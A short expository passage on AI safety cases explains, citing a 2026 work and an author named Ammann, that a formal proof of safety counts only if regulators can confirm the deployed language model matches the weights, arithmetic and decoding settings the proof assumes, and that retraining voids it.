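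Developers can also present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines the foundations of such cases for the most advanced AI. A proof could be one piece of evidence, but Ammann notes that a regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. For a language model, the regulator would have to confirm that the deployed service uses the weights, arithmetic and decoding settings that the proof assumes. If the developer retrains the model, the proof no longer applies.
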